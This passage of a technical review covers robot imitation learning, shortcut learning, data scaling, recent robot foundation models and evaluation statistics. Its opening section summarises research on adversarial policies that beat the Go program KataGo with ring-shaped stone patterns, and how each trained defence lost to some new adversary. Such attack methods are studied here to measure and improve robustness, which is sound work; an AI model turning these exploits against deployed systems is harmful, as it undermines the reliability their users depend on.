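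The adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo's way of judging whether stones are safe evidently works in ordinary games but fails on rings of stones, which rarely occur in those games. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. He won the deciding game by playing safely and protecting his lead.

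KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences against newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | New adversary's method | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
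|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such practice, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds | Another kind of ring | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds | The same kind, with more search by the defender | 4,096 | 4% |
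| A different network design, the vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence gave real protection, and one of the new adversaries almost stopped winning once the defended program searched more. But every defence lost to some adversary, and the new rings differed from earlier ones in ways that a human would find trivial. Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's usual network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The new design also lost, so they suspect the self-play training, in which a program plays only against an opponent that reasons as it does.

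Combining the two kinds of network may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and cut an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. An adversary trained against the combined network itself would be a harder test, since retraining often revived earlier attacks.

### Shortcuts in robot datasets

Large robot datasets contain accidental correlations, like the one between the coin and the end of the level. Open X-Embodiment, with more than a million recordings, combines many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so a policy can guess the task from the scene. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on this collection in simulation. They told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller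 datasets. All three instead picked up a drink can, a task found only in a different smaller dataset.

The effect also appeared with a real arm. Researchers trained π0 on one task filmed from camera position A and another filmed from position B, then swapped the positions. The model succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task it had learned from that camera position instead of the one in the instruction.

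Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, raised success on the swapped pairs to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour. The new data did not include the swapped pairs. It showed only that camera position does not determine the task, and the model generalised this to the original two objects. Adding computer-generated views from the other camera position raised success to 55%.

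### Removing joint positions

Most robot policies receive proprioceptive inputs, meaning the arm's joint angles or the gripper's position, as well as camera images. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these inputs act as a shortcut. They trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high, then changed the table's height. The results table gives the number of successes out of 30 attempts.

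| Input to the policy | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and position | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Images and position, with the height reading shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Images and position, with random errors of up to 5 cm in the height reading during training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, from two wide-angle wrist cameras and an overhead camera | 30 | 30 | 29 |

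The second row shows the cause most clearly. The table and the images had changed, but correcting one number restored every success, so the policy's movements evidently depended on absolute heights. As with the covered dashboard, giving the policy less information improved its results. Across several tasks, removing the position input raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% with objects or arms shifted sideways. Performance in the training conditions barely changed.

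The gain depends on two conditions. The policy must output movements relative to the gripper's current position, because the three other action representations the team tried all scored 0% at new heights, even without the position input. The cameras must also show everything the task requires. When both conditions hold, raising the table changes little that the policy can detect, since a wrist camera moves up with the gripper. The overhead camera still shows the change, and at a height of 100 centimetres the policy failed every time with that camera and succeeded every time without it. The developers have therefore assumed that absolute height doesn't matter. This suits picking up a pen, but could fail in a task where the arm has to avoid a shelf outside the cameras' view.

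*Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (Wang, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to limit the information a policy keeps from its inputs, including joint positions. It gives an upper bound on the gap between the policy's training error and its expected error, and this bound is lower when the policy keeps less information beyond what it needs to predict the action. But the bound assumes that the training data are a random sample of the situations the policy meets in use, so it does not cover a table at a height that never occurred in training.

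### When more varied data settles the ambiguity

Variety helps when it separates the cues. Xing and colleagues measure how closely a relevant factor u, such as the task, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera position, are linked in a dataset made of two equal parts. If the parts have no tasks or camera positions in common, the link is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and camera positions within each part, in bits. With one task and one camera position in each part, C is 0 and the link is 1, its maximum. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions in each part, C is 8 and the link falls to ⅓.

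The formula makes variety look more effective than it is. The link falls because there is more to know about the task, but the camera position still reveals which part of the dataset an example came from, so a policy can use it to rule out half of the tasks. Only overlap between the parts removes this clue, which is why the third object was so useful. If both parts contain the same tasks and positions in the same proportions, the link is zero.

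More varied training data can even make generalisation worse. In one simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on new pairings of task and position fell to zero, because each position now identified a single task.

Zhao and colleagues also trained with the position input at ten table heights from 75 to 84 centimetres, with 30 demonstrations at each. Success at 72 and 90 centimetres was only 12%, compared with 63% when they added random errors to the height reading and 98% when they removed the position input. Both test heights were outside the training range, so varying the height over a wider range might still work. The random errors may have worked better because they made the reading unreliable, while the varied demonstrations left it accurate.

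More data of the same kind can't help if a shortcut solves the training problem perfectly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyses a system in which one part of the policy can match its target exactly by copying an input, however much data it trains on. The developer has to change the inputs or the training target, or collect different information, such as the expert's response to the policy's own mistakes.

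Sometimes the training data don't show which goal the developer wants. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training, so the choice is a mistake only if the developer meant "line". A few training mazes with red lines and yellow gems would resolve the ambiguity, but the developer has to notice it first.

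Even in Go, a game with fixed rules, it can be hard to cover every case. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computing, and they think that training on enough different attacks might eventually make a program secure. But in their nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as teaching the program to resist them.

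## Real-robot tests with new objects, homes and tasks

Varied training data can stop a policy from relying on a shortcut, as the third object did in Xing and colleagues' work, but developers also need to know how much variety is enough. Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this on real robot arms in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations, trained policies on different portions of them, and ran more than 15,000 trials with objects or rooms absent from the training data.

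### Thirty-two rooms and thirty-two objects

Each policy learned a single task. In one, the arm picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a red coaster. In another, it places a computer mouse facing forwards on a mouse pad. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which are easy to carry from room to room. Lin and colleagues then trained diffusion policies on the recordings by behaviour cloning.

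They ran three experiments for each task, with about 120 demonstrations available from each training scene.

| Training data | Test | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 objects in one room | Eight new objects in the same room | 40 |
| One object in 1 to 32 rooms | The same object in eight new rooms | 40 |
| 1 to 32 rooms, each with its own object | Two new objects in each of eight new rooms | 40 |

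Testers gave up to three points for each step of a task, and the policy's score was its share of the available points. To limit bias, Lin and colleagues chose at random which of several policies controlled each attempt, and they used the same starting positions for every policy. They did not rely on error on held-out data because it often failed to match performance on the robot. Codevilla and colleagues found the same problem in driving.

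The policies generalised more easily to new objects than to new rooms. With eight training objects, they scored above 0.8 on unseen objects in both tasks, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. Adding training rooms raised scores in unseen rooms more slowly.

Extra demonstrations of the same scene soon stopped helping. When each room had its own object, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 rooms, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per room. In a larger dataset, with four objects in each of 16 rooms, performance barely changed after the first 800 of 6,400 demonstrations. This is probably because later demonstrations in a kitchen show the same worktop, light and bottle as the first 50. They may refine the arm's motion, but they provide no new evidence about which features of the kitchen are irrelevant to the task. Putting several objects in each room helped when there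 were few rooms but made little difference with 16.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many rooms as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In eight new rooms with new objects, the policies succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse. Lin and colleagues warn that tasks requiring more dexterity may need more than 50 demonstrations per room.

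### What the power law predicts

The scores roughly followed a power law. If S is the score and X is the number of training rooms, objects or room-object pairs, then

1 − S = βXᵅ

where β and α are constants fitted to the results and α is negative. The left-hand side is the gap between the policy's score and a perfect one. Under a power law, every doubling of X multiplies this gap by the same factor, 2ᵅ, so improvement continues but each further gain takes more rooms than the last. The number of demonstrations showed no clear power law when the rooms and objects stayed the same.

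For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict that a policy would need training on 1,191 room-object pairs to score 0.99. The policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, so the prediction implies that each doubling of the number of pairs removes about 30% of the remaining gap to a score of 1.

This prediction is fragile because it extends a line fitted to six data points to a dataset 37 times larger than the largest tested. The formula also has no term for errors that variety can't remove. For example, if the robot's gripper slipped often enough to lose 2% of the available points in every room, the score could never pass 0.98. Lin and colleagues recognise that such a limit may exist, but they had too few data points to estimate it.

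The results also depended on pretraining the visual network on a large collection of images, without which training in 32 rooms was not enough. The standard policy scored 0.90 on the pouring task. The same policy scored 0.03 without this pretraining, and 0.00 when its pretrained visual network stayed fixed during robot training. Smaller pretrained visual networks scored 0.66 and 0.81. Enlarging the part of the policy that generates actions did not help.

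### How little a few trials prove

Many robot results rest on 20 or fewer attempts per task. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 56% to 94%. A policy with a true rate of 56% would succeed 16 or more times in about one in 40 sets of 20 attempts, and a policy with a true rate of 94% would succeed 16 or fewer times about as often.

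Comparisons between policies are even less certain. If two policies both have a true success rate of 70% and each is tested 20 times, their results will differ by four or more successes over a fifth of the time. A developer could easily report one as 80% successful and the other as 60%. Estimating a success rate near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 attempts. At five minutes per attempt, testing one policy on one task would take 21 hours of robot time.

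A developer who wants to know how a robot will do in unfamiliar homes has to test it in many homes, because even 250 attempts in the same room are not enough. Lin and colleagues' 87.5% for towels came from 40 attempts, five in each of eight rooms. If these were independent, the confidence interval would be about 73% to 96%. But eight rooms are too few to represent every home. If the policy always failed in one home in ten, eight homes chosen at random would include none of those homes 43% of the time. The test therefore can't support Lin and colleagues' statement that such a policy can work in "any environment".

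### Labelled data in π0.7

Lin and colleagues varied the rooms and objects but not the task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence designed its 2025 model, π0.5, to work in homes that were not in its training data. It then turned to tasks that were not in the training data with π0.7, released in April 2026. *π0.7*, a paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues, compares the two models in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to both. Across 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, π0.7 followed significantly more instructions correctly than π0.5 or the intermediate model, π0.6.

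The main change was in the training data. A robotics company accumulates many recordings that it would normally discard, such as failed attempts, slow demonstrations and runs by earlier policies. Ai and colleagues kept these recordings and labelled them, a method they call context conditioning. The policy becomes π(a | o, C), where the context C can include:

- the overall task and the current step, such as "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler";
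- the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake;
- images of how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the step;
- whether the commands control the arm's joints or the position of its gripper.

In training, the network learns which actions go with which labels. In use, the developer sets the labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings. The policy can therefore learn about objects and movements from a clumsy demonstration without imitating its clumsiness. Training also leaves out parts of the context at random, so the policy can work with an incomplete prompt. A separate image-generating model produces the pictures of the next goal and updates them every four seconds or whenever the instruction changes.

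A controlled laundry-folding test supports this explanation. Ai and colleagues ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without the labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell, while without labels the additional data could make the policy worse.

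Another test checked whether π0.7 would follow an instruction that contradicted its training data. In the training recordings, the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dirty dishes in a tub, but now it was instructed to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. This is a harder version of the problem that made OpenVLA-OFT pick up the alphabet soup when told to fetch the tomato sauce. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models. In a further test, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the opposite direction. The generated goal images were critical for this task.

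### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Most of Physical Intelligence's laundry recordings came from a pair of small, light arms. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with two UR5e arms, industrial robots that are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms but no laundry folding, so the test combined a skill and a robot that had appeared only separately in training.

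π0.7 folded both towels and shirts. With the small arms, human operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. It could not have copied this whole movement from a folding demonstration, although it may have learned to grip from above in other UR5e tasks.

The size of the change between robots affected the results. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 could all set a table on a robot with no recordings of that task when the training data included recordings of it from several other kinds of robot. When the only recordings of a task came from the UR5e and the test used the smaller arms, π0.5 did badly but π0.6 still did well. π0.7 did clearly better than both at putting shirts in a bag with a single UR5e arm after training on two small arms.

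Ai and colleagues compared π0.7's shirt folding with that of ten people controlling the robot remotely. They averaged 375 hours of experience with remote control and had folded shirts with the small arms, but never with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practice.

| | Share of available points | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with generated goal images | 85.6% | 80% |

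The result is impressive and good evidence that π0.7 can do the task at a useful rate, but it can't establish that π0.7 and the people have equal success rates. Ten people making three attempts each gives only 30 attempts, and 24 successes out of 30 has a 95% interval of about 61% to 92%. (The published 80.6% does not correspond to any whole number of successes out of 30, so it must rest on a slightly different count or a different way of averaging.) The people were also operating an unfamiliar, awkward machine, and would presumably fold a shirt far better by hand. They would probably improve after a few more attempts, while π0.7 would need further training.

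### The air fryer

Ai and colleagues also gave π0.7 kitchen tasks for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations, including loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts when given only the overall instruction, then completed part of the task.

π0.7 did much better with coaching, in which a person gives one spoken-style instruction at a time: open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. π0.5 and π0.6 mostly failed with the same help because they could not follow the individual commands well enough. The researchers then used the instructions from several coached runs to train a second policy that issues the next instruction based on the scene, without anyone having to demonstrate the tasks by moving the arms by remote control. With this second policy in place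 of the person, π0.7 performed about as well on five new tasks as it had with live coaching.

The company then searched its training data for the source of this ability. It found two recordings from a home, one showing a robot pushing in an air fryer's basket and the other showing it putting the basket on the counter. It also found recordings of a different robot arm in DROID, a public dataset. The model had also learned from web images and text, and from videos of people.

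### Recombination or retrieval

Physical Intelligence interprets this as compositional generalisation, but a sceptic could argue that the policy retrieved a similar recording and reproduced it. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't determine for certain which tasks are new, since a related skill may appear under another label or in the middle of another task. They argue that "remixing" familiar behaviours is what compositional generalisation means.

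That reply is fair as a definition. The distinction between matching a recording and joining separate skills still matters for predicting failures, though it makes little difference to someone who only wants the potato cooked. A policy that depends on a close match will fail when the nearest recording is too different. One that can join separate skills should cope with many more tasks than its developers have recorded.

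The policy probably did not just retrieve a whole run for the air fryer, because neither of the two home recordings shows a robot loading food. However, the coached result is limited evidence of recombination, because the person broke the task into steps and put them in order. The policy only had to carry out short commands, several of which resembled commands in its training. The autonomous version then learned the order from coached runs of the same task. On its own, π0.7 finished only part of the task.

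Short tasks that needed no coaching are better evidence. π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan, although nobody had collected robot data for these tasks. To find out what this ability depended on, Ai and colleagues retrained the model once without the most varied 20% of its data and once without a random 20%. Removing the varied data reduced performance on the short tasks they tested much more than removing the random data. This shows that a variety of tasks helps, and not only a variety of rooms. It does not settle the dispute, because varied data both provides more skills to combine and makes a close match to the new task more likely. A more direct test would be to remove the recordings most similar to one new task, retrain the model, and measure how much its performance on that task drops.

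New tasks are harder. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, but are 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist AI, another robotics company, has focused on how quickly a pretrained model can learn a new task. According to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), the company presented its first model, GEN-0, as evidence that more pretraining data and computing improve what a robot can do once it is trained on a task. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that its successor, GEN-1, reached 99% success on certain tasks after roughly an hour of robot data for each, compared with about 64% for the previous system. The 99% figure measures reliability on practised tasks, so it is weak evidence of performance on new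 ones.

GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt a task after one demonstration without any change to its parameters. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the method. The model's input covers 30 seconds of camera images, other sensor readings and movements. An operator fills 3 to 12 seconds of this with a recorded demonstration, and the rest holds what the robot has just observed. The model then continues as though the robot had just recorded the demonstration itself. Language models use worked examples in a prompt in a similar way.

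This succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Success rose to 83% when the company instead trained the model for ten small parameter updates on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Skills learned from a single demonstration were also more easily disrupted than those learned through this training.

The demonstration can come from a person using hand-held grippers, from the robot, or from a simulator, even though the pretraining data contained no simulation. In a small but direct example of joining skills, the robot was given one demonstration of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it. It did both in sequence and supplied the movements in between, which neither recording included.

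The 59% would be easier to interpret if we also knew the success rate in the same scenes without a demonstration. When the only object on the table is a closed jar, the scene alone may be almost enough to identify the task. A stricter test would put several objects on the table and change only the demonstration, as researchers did in simulation by changing only the written instructions.

It is also hard to know how new the tasks were. Generalist did not deliberately add them to the pretraining data, but that data came from homes, warehouses and factories, and may well include jars and wallets. In one case the company looked for similar recordings. It had trained the model on five minutes of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a dustpan instead, the robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes and found nothing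 closely resembling this. The search could have missed movements that nobody described, and the dustpan runs are selected examples without a success rate.

Generalist's interpretation falls between the two sides of the dispute over π0.7. Ten updates changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests the training adjusted existing abilities instead of creating new ones. The company compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If that is right, one demonstration mainly identifies which task to do, and the skill comes from pretraining. The method should then fail on a movement unlike anything in the pretraining data, even if the demonstration is clear.

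### Gemini Robotics 2.5 in a car factory

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released its latest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it described as its most capable vision-language-action model (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, a humanoid robot worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while another model kept track of the work. The success rate was 96%, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

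Without those figures, the result is hard to assess. If 96% refers to individual brackets, a run of 20 would be entirely correct only 44% of the time, assuming independent errors. If it refers to complete sets, the robot is much more reliable. The number of trials also matters, because 24 successes out of 25 and 960 out of 1,000 are both 96%, but the first is consistent with a true rate as low as 80%.

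The factory result is also mainly about reliability on a practised task. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved greatly after a few weeks of additional training and fell only slightly on the real production line. Loose parts lie differently in the bin each time, so every grasp is slightly new, but the robot does not have to handle an unknown part or work out an unfamiliar job. The small drop is useful evidence that the skill carried over to a working factory, which a laboratory test can't establish.

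DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three of the results. Compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Overall, success rates rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, depending on the type of task. Success at the cup task alone rose by about 160%, so that range presumably gives averages over groups of tasks, and the three examples are among the larger gains.

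The preceding model, Gemini Robotics 2, had success rates that varied widely between similar tasks. According to DeepMind figures reproduced in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with multi-fingered hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but 36% of the time at screwing one in. To screw in a bulb, the robot has to line up the threads, which are already aligned when the bulb is in its socket. The same robot picked objects up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time.

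### Who chooses the tasks

Physical Intelligence, Generalist and DeepMind all chose the tasks they tested their own models on. This can inflate the results even if they run every trial honestly. Suppose a company tries 20 new tasks, with 20 attempts at each, and its robot has a true success rate of 50% on all of them. The best task will typically show a success rate of about 70% through luck alone. If the company publishes only its best few tasks, readers can't correct for this. A company can avoid the problem by fixing the list of tasks before testing and publishing every result, or by repeating the chosen tasks and reporting only the new attempts.

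The opposite risk is that developers tune their policies too closely to a fixed public test, as the drop in scores from LIBERO to LIBERO-Plus suggests.

*RoboArena* (2025) tries to avoid both problems by spreading the testing over a network of evaluators, with no fixed list of tasks, rooms or locations. An evaluator runs two policies on the same task and records which did better. The organisers then combine these preferences into a ranking. A common way to do this is to give each policy a strength s and assume that policy A beats policy B with probability

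1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

If two policies have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance. Policies are ranked by the strengths that best fit all the recorded preferences. Two policies can be ranked even if they are rarely compared directly, as long as both have been compared with the same other policies.

*RoboArena* ranked seven general-purpose policies using more than 600 paired trials, and found that this ranking was more accurate than those from conventional tests at a single site. Pairing also controls for some of the variation between rooms, because a dark kitchen or a slippery cup affects both policies. But seven policies form 21 pairs, so each pair was compared only about 29 times on average, and policies of similar ability may still be in the wrong order. A ranking also does not show how often each policy succeeds. The best of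 the seven could still drop half the cups it picks up, and a buyer would need separate trials in homes like their own to find out.

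## Experiments on correcting policies and detecting unfamiliar states

Even the best robot policies sometimes fail, and more often on new tasks. Developers can reduce these failures by collecting data from the states where the policy gets into trouble, letting the robot practise, or keeping its actions close to recorded examples. Some failures will remain, so the robot also needs a way to detect trouble while it works and a safe way to respond.

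### Human takeover during rollouts

DAgger asks an expert to label the states that the policy reaches, which is awkward when the expert is a person. A driver whose steering has no effect on the car gets no feedback, and one who shares control with the policy feels a lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the person full control during each correction:

1. The policy drives while a person watches.
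2. When the person judges that the car is in danger, they take over and steer it back to safety.
3. A recorder stores the observations and actions from this recovery only.
4. The person hands control back. After a batch of runs, the developer retrains the policy on all the data so far.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars about 30 metres apart. Each policy started from 10,000 examples of human driving and received further examples in rounds of up to 2,000. Over roughly a kilometre of testing per policy, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. The difference in road departures is encouraging, but a difference of one collision means little, and they warn that the test was small.

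The method needs a person who can spot danger and react in time. Switching back and forth between two controllers can also make the system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) describes two other versions of DAgger that automate the decision to switch. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the policy's action will be far from the expert's, and gives the expert control in those states. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to avoid rapid switching. For example, the expert might take over when the predicted risk rises above 0.8 and hand back control only when it falls below 0.3, so a risk hovering around 0.5 causes no switch.

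TubeDAgger replaces the second model with a tube that the developer computes before training around the expert's usual trajectories. The expert takes over when the robot strays too far from the centre of the tube. In simulated control tasks, this required fewer switches than the earlier methods. If the tube is too narrow, the expert does almost everything and the method turns into behaviour cloning. If it is too wide, the expert rarely steps in and training ends with a poor policy.

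### Calibrated noise

A human correction shows one way to recover from one position. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) turn each correction into many by adding noise that matches the policy's errors. They first compare the policy's predicted actions with the recorded correction to find the directions in which the policy tends to err. To find the size of the errors, they blend the policy's actions with the expert's in a simulator and measure how far the robot settles from the recorded path. They then shift the recorded states by random amounts of about that size and generate a smooth path from each shifted state back to the correction.

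The method was tested on a simulated three-jointed arm reaching through clutter, with a planning program as the expert. Behaviour cloning alone succeeded 68.0% of the time. The table gives success rates, in per cent, after one and five rounds of corrections. The noise levels are multiples of a joint's typical movement in one step.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections only, as in HG-DAgger | 79.9 | 87.3 |
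| Corrections with fixed noise of 4 | 82.7 | 89.2 |
| Corrections with fixed noise of 16 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Corrections with calibrated noise | 82.0 | 89.3 |

Calibrated noise scored 2.8 points higher on average than corrections alone. It did no better than the best fixed noise level, so its advantage is that the developer doesn't have to search for that level. Heavy noise helped at first but hurt later, probably because the policy's own errors had shrunk and the shifted states no longer resembled those the policy reached.

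The result was less clear for a simulated arm that used camera images to reach an engine lever. After two rounds, success was 63.4% with calibrated noise and 58.1% without, with standard errors of four to five points. Wang and Kantor shifted the joint readings in this task but reused the original images, so the images no longer matched the readings. As with Pomerleau's shifted road images, the corrective action comes from a formula, which could be wrong in a narrow gap.

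### Randomised simulation

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's lighting, textures, friction and masses at random during training. The policy then can't depend on any one setting, and the real world may fall within the range covered in training. ALVINN's computer-generated roads were an early form of this idea. In 2019 OpenAI used domain randomisation to train a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The real hand could solve the cube, but completed the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time.

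Developers now also train pretrained policies further on randomised scenes, as Fei and colleagues did with LIBERO. Their results show the method's main weakness. The retrained model performed well with moved cameras but still failed most tasks with new starting poses, which the extra data did not vary.

Too much variation can also make a policy overcautious. If friction varies widely and the policy cannot estimate it, the policy must use the same grip for dry and wet glasses. A grip tight enough for the wettest glass may break a delicate one. A policy with memory can do better, because it can tighten its grip after detecting a slip.

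### Practice after imitation

Corrections mostly fix large mistakes. They do little for speed or fine control, because even skilled operators intervene inconsistently. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence improved a vision-language-action model by letting it practise. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with human corrections, and a person records whether it succeeded. A second network, the value function, then learns to predict how many steps remain until success.

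In this scheme each step costs 1 and a failed attempt costs a large extra amount. If V is the predicted total reward from the current moment onwards, the advantage of the actions taken over N steps is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps. If the robot works for 10 steps and the prediction falls to 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so those actions saved 10 steps. If the robot instead drops the shirt in those 10 steps and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −60.

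The developers label an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, but count every human correction as positive. They train the policy on all the labelled data, including the failures, and ask for positive actions when the robot is in use. The method therefore doesn't need to calculate the probability of an action, which is difficult for flow policies.

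Compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone, the model trained with practice had more than twice as many successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly half the failure rate on both tasks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours. Output at box assembly fell after the first round of practice, then doubled after the second.

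Amin and colleagues targeted a single known failure in one experiment. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can fix an edge case once a developer has found it and can set it up repeatedly.

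The process still depends on people to judge attempts and reset the scene. The robot explores mainly through small random variations in what it already does, so it is unlikely to discover a very different method. Each policy was tested on the task it had practised, so these results can't show whether practice helps with other tasks.

### Whether practice helps with new scenes and objects

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested this in MolmoSpaces, the collection of simulated rooms. They started with π0.5, which could pick up the training objects about 30% of the time, and let it practise on between one and 144 tasks. Each task was to pick up a particular object in a particular room. They compared several ways of learning from the attempts, including these:

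- retraining the policy on its own successful attempts;
- leaving the policy unchanged but sampling 32 possible actions each time and carrying out the one that a critic, a network trained to predict future reward, rates highest;
- training the policy itself to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

Practice on a single task improved the policy's performance on that task but made it worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. Practice on many tasks, with a critic used in training, raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and up to 39 points on new objects. Policies retrained only on successes generalised much less.

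Variety in the objects mattered most. Practising with one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with other objects, while practising with more objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. Lin and colleagues had found new rooms harder than new objects, but their new objects were the same type as the old ones, whereas a new object in Korniak and colleagues' tests could require a different grasp.

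The gains varied by object. Success with forks and knives rose once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grasp. With wine bottles, the policy trained with the critic succeeded 12% of the time after practice on 144 tasks, well below its starting level. The unchanged policy reached 44% when the critic chose among its actions. Changing the policy had apparently damaged a skill it already had, and selecting among its existing actions avoided this.

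Practice can therefore improve generalisation, but mainly to tasks that resemble the practised ones. On LIBERO, where the tasks differ more from each other, no method improved performance on unseen tasks, and practice on more tasks only reduced the forgetting. The gains also required many attempts. At 200 attempts per task, 144 tasks take 28,800 attempts, which would take a single real robot 20 days without a break at one minute per attempt. Korniak and colleagues ran all their attempts in simulation.

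### Retrieving nearby examples

Behaviour cloning normally discards the demonstrations after training. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) introduces DARP, a method that keeps them and uses them at every step. DARP finds the stored states closest to the current one, typically about 500. For each, a network receives the stored state, the expert's action there and the difference between the stored state and the current one, and outputs an action. The robot carries out the average of these actions.

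Using differences between states can make an unfamiliar state easier to handle. A gripper three centimetres to the left of every recorded path is in a new position, but many pairs of recorded states are three centimetres apart, so the network has often been trained on differences of that size. Pfeifer and colleagues checked this explanation in six pairs of runs in which cloning failed and DARP succeeded. When the results began to diverge, the state was rarer than 99% of training states, but the differences were within the usual range.

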